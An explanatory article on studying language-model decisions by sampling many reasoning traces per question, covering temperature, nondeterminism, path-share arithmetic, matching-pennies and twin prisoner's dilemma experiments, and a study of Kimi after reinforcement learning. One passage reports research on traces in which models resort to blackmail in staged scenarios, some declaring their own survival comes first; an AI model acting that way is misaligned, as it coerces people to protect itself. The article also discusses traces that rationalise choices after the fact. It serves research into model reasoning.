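# Sampling many reasoning traces per question to study how language models reach decisions

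## What is sampled, and how reasoning paths relate to choices

To study how language models reach decisions, researchers ask a model the same question many times and record its reasoning trace and choice each time. They then sort the pieces of reasoning into types and examine how the mix of types relates to the choices. Researchers have used this method on cooperation games, job application screening, and staged scenarios in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone.

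The method applies to reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" at once and then defends that answer line by line. The reasoning model compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Much of the research on traces examines whether reasoning models also sometimes choose an answer first and justify it afterwards, but less visibly.

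A *reasoning trace* is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer in one run. The *final choice* is the option it gives at the end. In the notation of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the model receives a context C and produces a trace R, a sequence of sentences R₁ to Rₙ, followed by an answer A. Many recent models put markers around R, so a program can separate the trace from the answer.

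### Why one question yields many traces

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting rescales the probabilities before the draw. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the more likely one.

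Each token, once drawn, joins the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole trace is therefore a long product:

P(trace | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A different draw near the beginning changes every later factor, so two runs that part company early can end up as quite different arguments.

Even at temperature 0, a model often produces different traces for the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different replies. The model ran without reasoning, but the mechanism is the same. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New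 York" and eight wrote "New York City". The replies differed because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When He replaced the relevant code with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Even a perfectly repeatable trace at temperature 0 would be a poor summary of the model's reasoning. If a model would use one argument 60% of the time and another 40%, always taking the most likely token may produce the first argument every time and never the second. At ordinary temperatures, a trace of several thousand tokens almost never recurs word for word, so researchers count types of trace instead of identical traces. Here, a *reasoning path* means a type of reasoning that several traces can share, such as "argues from dominance". Either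 the researcher or a clustering method defines it.

### The procedure

Before sampling, researchers have to fix the question's wording, the option labels and their order, the instruction to reason, the model version and the temperature, and keep them the same in every run. One wording with one order and labelling is a *prompt variant*. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether models can randomise in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. He labelled the options with three pairs of neutral letters, assigned each pair to the options both ways round and listed the options in both orders, giving 12 variants of each question.

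In his results for the symmetric version of the game, the model Gemma 4, with reasoning on, picked the first-listed option in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Pooling both orders of the options gives 50% for each, which looks random even though the model always chose by position. It is safer to calculate the proportions for each variant before pooling them.

Next the researcher samples N traces, each in a fresh conversation so that no earlier answer influences a later one. Foster collected 40 valid replies per variant from models on his own hardware and 10 from commercial models, where every reply costs money. To record the final choice, he told the reasoning models to end with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X", which a program can read without error. The researcher also needs to save the trace, but the commercial providers Foster used return a summary of the reasoning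 instead of the full text.

Sorting the traces into paths is the step that takes the most judgement. A keyword rule, a human reader or a second language model can assign labels from a fixed list, or an algorithm can group traces by similarity. The arithmetic below requires every trace to fall on exactly one path, and many labelling schemes don't meet that condition. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each trace for 17 possible justifications, and a trace could contain several of them. To turn such labels into paths, the researcher has to add a rule, such as assigning each trace to the consideration on which it finally rests, with a residual path for traces that fit nowhere. The definition of a path should also leave out the final choice. If "symmetry" in effect means "ends by cooperating", every symmetry trace will end in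 cooperation by definition, which reveals nothing about how reasoning relates to choice.

What remains is to cross-tabulate paths against choices, and to interpret the table. Both are easier to follow with a concrete decision in hand.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays against a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Both players know they reason in the same way. The twin is easy to supply for a language model, since the other player can be a second copy of the model.

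Two arguments lead to opposite answers. According to the dominance argument, I should defect because my choice cannot affect my twin's, and defecting gets me $1,000 more whatever she does. According to the symmetry argument, I should cooperate because my twin and I are going through the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion, so the only outcomes open to us are a million each or a thousand each.

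Philosophers have built a theory of rational choice around each answer. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what it would cause. The agent's choice has no causal effect on the twin's, so defecting earns exactly $1,000 more however likely the twin is to cooperate, and the theory prescribes defection. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an act by how good an outcome it is evidence for. The agent's cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, so the theory prescribes cooperation. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the probability that the two choices match exceeds 50.05%.

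The dispute is old and unresolved. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the game is the same puzzle as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a box or left it empty, depending on what it forecast the player would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sides with defection and describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious". Yudkowsky and Soares defend cooperation with their own theory, in which the agent asks which output of the shared decision procedure would be best. This differs from evidential reasoning, which asks which act would be good news. A path called "argues from symmetry" covers both kinds of reasoning, so a researcher who cares about the difference would need two paths.

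The game is useful for studying traces because it has no agreed answer key and its two main arguments are easy to recognise. Kundu and colleagues found both arguments when they told models how similar the other player was to them and read some of the traces by hand. Some models, including GPT 5.4 mini, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defect even at 100% similarity. Others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to compute an expected value.

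### The path–choice identity

Suppose every trace falls on one path. Then the probability of a choice breaks up as follows:

P(choice | question) = sum over paths of P(path | question) × P(choice | path, question)

P(path | question) is the *path share*, the proportion of traces that follow the path. P(choice | path, question) is the *choice rate given a path*, the proportion of traces on that path that end in the choice. The equation is the law of total probability, and it holds exactly for the counts in any sample, even if the reasoning has no effect on the choice.

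In an invented example, a researcher gives a model the twin prisoner's dilemma 100 times under wording A. The model reasons from dominance in 60 traces and defects in 54 of them. It reasons from symmetry in the other 40 and defects in 4. The overall defection rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, or 58%. Wording B stresses that the other player is an exact copy. The model now reasons from dominance in only 30% of traces and from symmetry in 70%. The defection rates on the two paths remain 90% and 10%, so the overall rate falls to 34%. The 24-point fall comes entirely from the change in how often the model takes each path.

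| Wording | Dominance share | Symmetry share | Defection rate given dominance | Defection rate given symmetry | Defection overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 90% | 10% | 34% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| D | 30% | 70% | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| E | 30% | 70% | 100% | 40% | 58% |

With two paths, a shift in their shares changes the overall choice rate by the size of the shift times the gap between the two paths' choice rates, here 30 points × 0.8 = 24 points. If the defection rates had been 60% and 55%, the same 30-point shift would have moved defection by only 1.5 points.

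Wording C, which perhaps adds a line asking the model to consider both players' interests, keeps the share of traces that give each argument the same as under A. But only half of the traces that give the dominance argument end in defection, and overall defection again falls to 34%. Someone who recorded only the choices could not tell B from C, even though B changed which argument the model raised and C changed how often the dominance argument led to defection.

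Under wording D, the shares and the rates both change, and defection falls by 36 points from its level under A. Changing either one alone would lower defection by 24 points. Those two effects add up to 48 points, more than the actual fall, because a trace that has left the dominance path is no longer affected by the lower defection rate on that path. If the shares are changed first, they account for 24 points and the rates for 12. Changing the rates first gives the reverse, and averaging the two orders gives 18 each. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a study that splits up a change this way should state which convention it uses.

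The choice rate can stay the same while the reasoning behind it changes. Defection is 58% under both wording A and wording E, but under E the shares of the two reasoning paths are reversed and the defection rate within each path is higher.

### From voting on answers to studying paths

Sampling many traces per question began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) observed that a hard problem usually allows several routes to its one correct answer, and guessed that correct reasoning paths would reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones. They drew 40 outputs per question, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and took the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

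Wang and colleagues treat the reasoning as a latent variable and sum over it to reach the answer. Their sum has the same form as the path–choice identity, except that it runs over individual traces without first grouping them into types. They use "reasoning path" to mean one sampled trace. They also tried weighting each output by the probability that the model gave it. Weighting by the raw probability scored only 59.9%, while weighting by the probability adjusted for output length scored 74.1%, practically the same as a plain vote. The method discards the traces after the vote.

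Taking a majority vote makes sense for arithmetic, where the goal is the right number and how the model got there matters little. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a majority vote would report "defect" under wording A and "cooperate" under wording B, and discard the information that explains the difference. Later researchers kept the traces and studied them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a reasoning model defines a distribution over traces and that a single trace is inadequate evidence of what causes a decision. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the distribution over possible final answers as a trace unfolds, by stopping at selected points and sampling new continuations from each.

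### Three claims about a kind of reasoning

A table of reasoning paths and choices can lead readers to conclude that a kind of reasoning occurs, that it is associated with a choice, or that it causes the choice. These conclusions differ greatly in strength.

Showing that symmetry reasoning occurs requires readable traces and reliable labels, but not the model's final choices. One clear instance proves that the model can produce the argument, whereas estimating how often it does so requires many traces.

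Showing that symmetry reasoning goes with cooperation requires recording the choices as well as the reasoning, and sampling enough traces with and without the symmetry argument to compare their cooperation rates. Kundu and colleagues found that "superrationality", their label for reasoning close to the symmetry argument, appeared in more of the traces as the stated similarity rose, up to 96%, and most of their models also cooperated more. But the similarity score was part of the prompt, so it could have raised both the use of the argument and cooperation separately. The comparison is cleanest between traces written under the same prompt, including the same score.

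Showing that the argument causes the choice is harder. Within one prompt variant the question is identical in every run, so it cannot explain why some traces end in cooperation and others in defection. Apart from rounding, the runs differ only in which tokens the software drew. But something early in the text can still determine both the argument and the choice. Suppose that under wording A the model's opening sentence already leans towards one option, and the rest of the trace supplies an argument to suit. The table would still show 90% against 10%, so distinguishing this case from one where the argument determines the choice requires an intervention. An experimenter could let the model write its opening and then give every trace the dominance argument in place of whatever would have followed. Defection would stay at 58% if the opening determines the choice, and rise towards 90% if the argument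 does.

The reasoning text seems to influence some choices and have little bearing on others. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier findings that decisions consolidate early in a trace and that the remaining text has little bearing on the answer, which raises the worry that this text is after-the-fact rationalisation. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that for some prompts the model has in effect settled its behaviour before it writes any reasoning, so sampling will show much the same choice rate on every path. For other prompts, the model decides during the trace, and sentences that weigh up one option or the other often change the probability of the final behaviour.

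Evidence for a causal claim therefore comes from changing the reasoning while keeping the question the same. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into the trace and let the model continue from there, with 100 generations per query in each condition, then compared how often an expected element still appeared in the answer. Macar and colleagues instead removed sentences from traces in which models resort to blackmail, and had the model write new continuations. In some of those traces, the model declares that its own survival comes first. When the researchers removed these declarations and kept similar ones from reappearing later in the trace, the distribution of outcomes hardly changed, which indicates that the stated motive did little to cause the blackmail.

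## Sampling whole traces in games and decision-theory questions

In the simplest studies of reasoning traces, researchers sample many complete traces without editing them, record the choice each one reaches, and compare the choices between wordings of a question or between versions of a model. This can show which reasoning accompanies which choice, but not that the reasoning causes the choice.

Two studies from 2026 sampled whole reasoning traces. Foster gave six models the same game in many wordings. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, an August post on the internet forum LessWrong, compared one model's responses to the same questions before and after training.

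### The matching pennies experiment

The game comes from a 2001 study of human players by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. The player who wants a match, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Top matches Left, and Bottom matches Right. With a base prize of $100, the payoffs are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $100 × k, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
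| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8, and it affects only Row's prize for matching on Top.

A predictable player does worse in this game, so in equilibrium both players randomise. Each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between their two options, since otherwise the other would always choose the better one. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 100p + 200(1 − p) dollars from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) from Right, which are equal only at p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 100kq + 100(1 − q) from Top and 100q + 200(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal at q = 1/k.

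A bigger prize for Row should therefore leave Row's play unchanged and make Column play Left less often: half the time at k = 2, a quarter at k = 4 and an eighth at k = 8. People don't play this way. In Goeree and Holt's high-prize game, 96% of the subjects in Row's position chose Top.

Foster ran three open-weight models on his own hardware and three commercial models through their providers. Each model played both roles, at all three values of k and with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, though no money changed hands. The prompt described a one-off choice against "another participant" and did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to maximize its earnings. Across the 12 prompt variants, each open-weight model gave 480 valid replies per game and role, or 1,440 after pooling the three base prizes. Each commercial model gave 120, or 360 after pooling.

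With reasoning on, the pooled results at the two higher prizes were as follows:

| | Row: Top, k = 4 | Row: Top, k = 8 | Column: Left, k = 4 | Column: Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
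| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |

When playing as Row, every model pursued its own large prize, much as the human subjects did. Foster's tests reject equilibrium play in all 24 cells, including those where Claude Haiku played as Column, which came closest to equilibrium.

An average of this kind could come from a model that varies its choice on the same prompt or from one that gives the same answer to a given prompt every time. Gemma 4 as Row mostly repeated the same answer. In 65 of the 72 versions of its prompt at k = 4 and k = 8 (12 variants, three base prizes, two multipliers), all 40 replies chose Top. The pooled share, almost 100%, therefore gives a fair picture of what the model does. A pooled share near one half would be harder to interpret because either kind of model could produce it.

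### Pooled shares that hide fixed choices

With reasoning off, at k = 4 and a base prize of $100, Gemma 4 as Row followed the order in which the options were listed. It chose Top in all 240 replies to the six variants that list Top first, and in none of the 240 replies to the six that list it second. Its overall share of Top was exactly 50%, which matches the equilibrium share, only because half the variants list Top first.

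Reasoning does not always remove the problem. Nemotron picked the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies as Column. At k = 4 and $100, its share of Left was between 85% and 100% in each variant that listed Left first, and between 0% and 7.5% in each variant that listed it second. Its overall share of Left as Column stayed at about 47% whether k was 4 or 8, which could look like a player mixing evenly and ignoring the other side's prize.

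Labels can also affect a model's choices, so reversing the list is not a sufficient check. With reasoning off, Nemotron picked the first-listed option 49.9% of the time, showing no overall position preference, but it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Researchers therefore need to test each action with both letters as well as in both positions.

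At k = 2, the pooled share of Top is uninformative because it is one half, apart from sampling error, whatever the model does. The game is then symmetric, so swapping both players' actions gives the same game. A variant that calls Top "J" and lists it first is word for word the same prompt as one that calls Top "F" and lists it second, so the two variants' shares of Top add up to 100%, again apart from sampling error. With reasoning on, all six models in fact chose the first-listed action in nearly every reply as Row. Each commercial model did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies, and each of the others in at least 1,432 of 1,440.

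Foster also calculated how often two replies to the same prompt version agree, which shows how fixed a model's choices are. If a model picks one of two options with probability p, two independent replies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when both options are equally likely. Gemma 4's replies agreed 97% of the time when it played Row at k = 4 without reasoning. Nemotron's replies agreed 89% of the time when it played Column at k = 4 with reasoning, compared with 62.5% in equilibrium.

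An opponent could profit from this. For each prompt, half of the replies were used to find the opponent's best fixed action, which was then scored on the other half. Against Nemotron with reasoning, the opponent earned 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes, the largest gain against any of the six models.

For most models, the order of the options stopped mattering when reasoning was on and the payoffs favoured one action. For Gemma 4 as Column and the three commercial models in both roles, the tests found differences between variants in only 3 of 42 cells, about as many as expected by chance. But a researcher can't know in advance which model will behave like Nemotron.

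### The reasons in the matching pennies traces

Foster used a keyword search to code the reasoning in every reply at the $100 base prize, and he read and coded 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8 himself.

The keyword counts show that the relevant theory appears in the models' traces. Gemma 4 mentioned a mixed strategy in 99.8% of its traces as Row at k = 4, and chose Top in 99.8% of them, so mentioning a mixed strategy is different from playing one. A code that applies to nearly every trace also can't explain why a model chooses one option over the other.

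The word "arbitrary" is more informative. It appears in 41% of Gemma 4's traces when it plays Row at k = 2, where the payoffs give no reason to prefer either action, and in about 2% and 1% at the higher prizes. It also appears in about 90% of Nemotron's traces when it plays Column at k = 4 and k = 8. In those games Nemotron nearly always took the first-listed action, so a choice described as arbitrary in the trace can still be very predictable.

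In all 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku, out of the 68 he read, the model worked on the equilibrium mix and then justified a single action. In three of the Claude Haiku replies, the model got its own side of the mix wrong or left it unfinished. In one Gemma 4 trace, the model writes that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continues "But since I have to pick one", and chooses Top.

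The justifications differ by role. When Qwen3.8 plays Row, it treats Column's two actions as equally likely in five of its six replies. At k = 4, that makes Top worth $250 on average and Bottom $150. Gemma 4 calculates that Top has the higher expected payoff whenever Column plays Left with a probability above 1/k. In half of its replies, it then judges that the probability is above 1/k. In the other half, it points out that Top has the same worst case as Bottom and a better best case.

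As Column, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku used two main arguments. Replies that chose Right cited its larger weight in the equilibrium, on the grounds that if the theory prescribes Right three times in four, Column should pick Right. Replies that chose Left treated the two options as tied for Column and picked the one with higher joint earnings. The argument in the five Gemma 4 replies of this type is that Row will make its best response to either choice, which leaves Column with $100 both ways. At k = 4, Left then earns the two players $500 in total, and Right only $300.

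In this sample the argument matches the choice perfectly, but the way the arguments are labeled makes the match less informative. Right always has the larger equilibrium weight in these games, so a trace labeled with the rule "take the action with the larger weight" has to end in Right.

The sample also doesn't show how common each argument is. Foster drew equal numbers of Left and Right replies for these two models as Column because he wanted to see how they reached each choice. The sample therefore gives the probability of an argument given a choice, not the probability of a choice given an argument. Estimating how common each argument is requires weighting the replies by how often each choice occurs. Gemma 4 chose Left in about 18% of its Column replies at this base prize. If every Left reply relied on joint earnings, as the five Foster read did, that argument's share would be about 18%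 rather than the 50% in the sample, but five traces are very weak evidence that every Left reply did.

In its 20 replies, Gemini based its choices on predictions about the opponent. As Row, it mostly judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, so it chose Right every time. These beliefs contradict each other, because a Row player who expected Column to play like Gemini would choose Bottom. Gemini also named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row at k = 4, so in those replies it had recognised a published experiment and may have been recalling its results.

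The codes have two limitations. Foster wrote the keyword rules and the reading categories after looking at the replies, then applied them to the same replies. For the commercial models, he had only the providers' summaries of the reasoning. Some form of the word "equilibrium" appears in 22% of GPT-6 Luna's replies and 99% of Gemma 4's, although both models almost always chose Top at the higher prizes. Luna may have reasoned differently, or the summaries may have left out the game theory.

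### Imagined coin flips

A model might fail to play the equilibrium because it doesn't try to randomise or because it can't. To separate these explanations, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the letter with the higher stated probability in all 3,840 of their replies to prompts with unequal probabilities.

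The choices were less random than the traces make them look. A keyword search for imagined draws, such as a die that "landed on" some number, matched 64.5% of Gemma 4's 4,320 traces. At most 480 of these matches came from the condition with equal probabilities, so more than 2,300 came from conditions with unequal probabilities. None of those traces ended in the less likely letter, which real draws would have produced about 17% of the time. The search also matches hypothetical sentences about how a die might land, so fewer traces probably contain an actual imagined result. Still, a trace that describes a random draw is poor evidence that the choice was random.

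When he offered the models a tool that returns a random number, all six came close to the stated probabilities. In the game, though, Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but only 7% at the higher prizes, where it kept choosing Top. So the lack of a random number doesn't explain why it failed to mix at the higher prizes.

### Kimi before and after training

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* studies Kimi K2.6, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. The researchers trained the model on 32 prompts based on the twin prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to write the kind of text that has earned high scores. In the basic version of the dilemma, two players earn 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator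 loses 1.

At each training step, Kimi wrote 16 traces per prompt, and each trace's score was the average it would earn against the other 15. If 12 traces cooperate and 4 defect, a cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47 points. A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 24/15 = 1.6 points. Defectors score higher however the group divides, so training reinforces defection and the causal reasoning that leads to it. The researchers wanted to know whether this effect would spread to abstract questions about causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

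They printed three traces, from training steps 1, 35 and 70, for a prompt about two market stalls that must each hold or cut their prices. All three contain the dominance argument. In the first two, Kimi then reasons that an identical copy will reach the same answer, and holds its price. In the third, Kimi notes that the other stall runs the same model, but then returns to the dominance argument and cuts its price. A keyword code for "dominates" would put all three traces on the same path, even though Kimi bases its choice on dominance only in the third.

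Kimi's stated views moved in the same direction. When the researchers asked for its overall favourite decision theory, with 1,000 samples, it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. They also used the attitudes section of the DTBench benchmark (Oesterheld et al., 2024). The section has 130 questions, and each answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 had moved the other way.

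### A hostile trace and a thousand others

One benchmark question concerns Newcomb's problem. The player can take only a closed box, whose contents depend on a prediction of the player's choice ("one-boxing"), or take both that box and a second one containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing. The question includes the result of a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. The model must say whether, taking this into account, it agrees more with EDT or with CDT.

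Before training, Kimi wrote that the view of a large majority in a "cognitively sophisticated group" counts as evidence, and answered EDT. After training, it called LessWrong's users "wannabe rationalists" and "amateurs", and answered CDT. Anyone who read only these two traces would suspect that training had turned the model against the forum. The researchers say they cherry-picked the excerpts slightly, and the second trace comes from an earlier training run, when they were still changing the prompts.

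They then sampled the question about 1,000 times from each version of the model. CDT answers rose from 118 of 997 to 253 of 998. But the hostility was already present in the untrained model's traces, where one passage calls LessWrong "a hive mind" and another blames its preference for one-boxing on "a cult of personality". These were among the most striking sentences in 1,000 traces, but milder ones were common.

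To count them, the researchers used a list of 25 hostile terms. Among the traces that answered CDT, the share with a negative claim about LessWrong using at least one of these terms *fell* after training, from just over half to just over a third. Over the same period, the share of all traces that were both hostile and answered CDT *rose* by about 40%. The two results fit together because the second share is a product:

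P(hostile and CDT) = P(CDT) × P(hostile | CDT)

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered CDT | 118 of 997 (11.8%) | 253 of 998 (25.4%) |
| Hostile, among those that answered CDT | just over 1/2 | just over 1/3 |
| Hostile and answered CDT, among all traces | about 6% | about 8.5% |

After training, the share of traces that answered CDT slightly more than doubled, while the share of those that contained an insult fell by about a third, so traces with both became roughly 40% more common. These figures cover only the traces that answered CDT, so they don't measure total hostility in either version.

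A word list can miss contempt expressed politely, so the researchers also compared tone. They gave Claude Opus 5 two paragraphs that mention LessWrong, without saying which traces they came from, and asked which was more positive towards the forum. They used many such comparisons to calculate an Elo score for each trace, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess.

Traces that answered CDT had lower sentiment scores, both before training (p = 0.0016) and after it (p = 0.0008). Average sentiment also fell after training (p = 0.011), but the researchers found no clear difference between the two versions of the model among traces with the same answer. The overall drop probably reflects the larger number of CDT answers, which were already less friendly.

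This comparison covered only a few traces, and the researchers say it may have been too small to detect a difference within each answer. The judge did not know the source of a paragraph but could often tell from the text which theory it favoured, and might have marked down arguments for CDT. Spot checks suggested that this was not the main cause of the result. The judge also had to pick a winner even when two paragraphs seemed equal.

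The researchers think the hostility mostly follows from Kimi's leaning towards CDT, partly because Kimi often raises problems with EDT before it says anything bad about the forum. That order is suggestive, but nobody removed the hostile sentences to test whether they help produce the CDT answer.

Answers to other questions showed little sign of a general hostility. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong users are systematically overconfident, "yes" answers fell from 80 of 100 before training to 58 of 100 after. The effect of training depended heavily on how the question was worded. Training raised Kimi's agreement that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational from 0 of 20 answers to 18 of 20. But when asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi answered "yes" 0 times out of 20 both before and after training.

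### Asking each model once

Some surveys of models' views on decision theory ask each model once and tabulate the answers. Kimi's figures show how uncertain the result can be. Asking Kimi the survey question once before training and once after would have given the same answer about 69% of the time, a move from EDT to CDT about 22% of the time, and a move from CDT to EDT about 9% of the time. The trained model's first answer was EDT, which went into its benchmark result.

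The benchmark comparison is still informative because it covers 130 questions. If training had no effect, single answers would flip in both directions about equally often, but 24 flipped one way and 2 the other. The comparison can't show which questions changed.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory, the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, as their favourite 100 times out of 100. One answer from each would have been enough to learn its favourite, but only repeated sampling can show that a model is this consistent. Repeating a single wording would still not reveal a preference for the first-listed option.

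### Rules for designing a study

A study of this kind should rotate the order and labels of its options so that each option appears in each position under each label, and report the choice rate and path shares for every variant. The same precaution applies to the Kimi study, because EDT is option A and CDT is option B in both of the printed traces for the survey question. Running the question with the labels exchanged would test whether part of the rise in CDT answers comes from a new preference for the letter B.

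Foster's results also show why each trace needs a fresh conversation. When he let models see their earlier choices and asked for equal probabilities, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. The average matched the requested probabilities exactly, but the choices depended heavily on one another, so they could not count as separate samples.

Replies that break off or give no usable answer should be counted. Qwen3.8 hit the 16,384-token limit in 285 of 3,024 game replies, nearly all of them at k = 4 and k = 8. Those two settings made up 2,016 of the replies, so the limit cut off roughly one in seven of their traces. The cut-off traces were the longest, and they may well have contained different reasoning from the rest. After Foster doubled the limit, only 7 of 8,648 replies reached it.

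Where the researcher can't recover such traces, they can only report a range. Suppose 60% of all traces end in Top, 26% end in Bottom and 14% break off. Without the limit, the share of Top could be anywhere from 60% to 74%. Dropping the broken traces would give about 70% and hide this uncertainty.

Finally, the choice rates hold only for the settings that produced them, so the study should state the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, the token limit and the amount of reasoning requested. With reasoning off, raising Qwen3.8's temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 increased the average share of its less common choice in the game from 9% to 31%. Some settings are easy to overlook, such as the instruction in Qwen3.8's chat template, which formats the prompt before the model receives it, that sets the reasoning effort to "xhigh" by default. The list will be incomplete for commercial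 models because their providers don't disclose every setting.

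## Labelling traces with a fixed list of reasons

To count how often a reason appears in hundreds of traces, a researcher needs a fixed list of reasons and a rule for when each one applies. Each entry on the list is called a *code*. Social scientists have long coded interviews and newspaper articles. In studies of language models, another model often assigns the codes.

Some studies label text other than the reasoning trace. They use either a *rationale*, a short justification that the prompt asks the model to give with its choice, or the explanation in the final answer. A reasoning model may have written a long trace before either of these and given different reasons in it, so findings about rationales and explanations may not hold for traces.

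### Building the list

The labels can come from an existing theory, such as the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The lowest two stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle two concern social expectations and rules, and the highest two concern abstract principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used these stages to label models' responses to moral dilemmas.

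Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, built their list from the traces instead. They asked models which of two groups to save from death, such as five rich people or four poor people. They had already labelled some traces without a fixed list, and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a list from the results. The researchers then revised it until it covered most of the reasons in the traces. The final list has 17 codes, including "save more lives", "equal moral worth", "random or arbitrary" and "other".

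A list built this way fits the question it came from but may fit others badly. For DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral dilemmas, Blandfort and colleagues had to add six codes. Four of these (preventing harm, honesty, duty and weighing consequences) supplied the main reason in 88% of the traces that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote when the prompt contained only the dilemma. The original list would have missed the main reason in nearly all of these traces. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, a quarter of the comparable traces were labelled "other" even with the longer list.

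A code can name a topic or state an argument, and this also affects what it can show about choices. "Mentions how long the game will last" names a topic, which a model can use to argue for either option. "The game will probably go on, so defecting now will lower my payoff later" states an argument for cooperating. Topic codes are easier to apply, but a table of topics and choices is harder to interpret.

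### Keyword rules, human readers and judge models

A keyword rule takes very little compute and gives the same labels every time it is run. But a search for "dominates" misses traces that make the dominance argument in other words, such as "I earn $1,000 more whatever she does". It also picks up traces like Kimi's first two, in which the model raises the argument but decides on other grounds. Keyword rules work best for distinctive words, such as "arbitrary" in Foster's matching pennies traces.

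A human reader can recognise an argument in unfamiliar words and notice when the model raises it only to reject it. But reading takes time, and two readers may label the same trace differently.

A *judge model* is a language model that takes the code definitions and a trace and returns a label for each code. It can handle paraphrase and follow arguments across thousands of traces, but its labels depend on how it interprets the definitions. Blandfort and colleagues prompted their judge to quote relevant text for each reason it found, which lets a person check the label against the trace.

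### Mentioning a reason and acting on it

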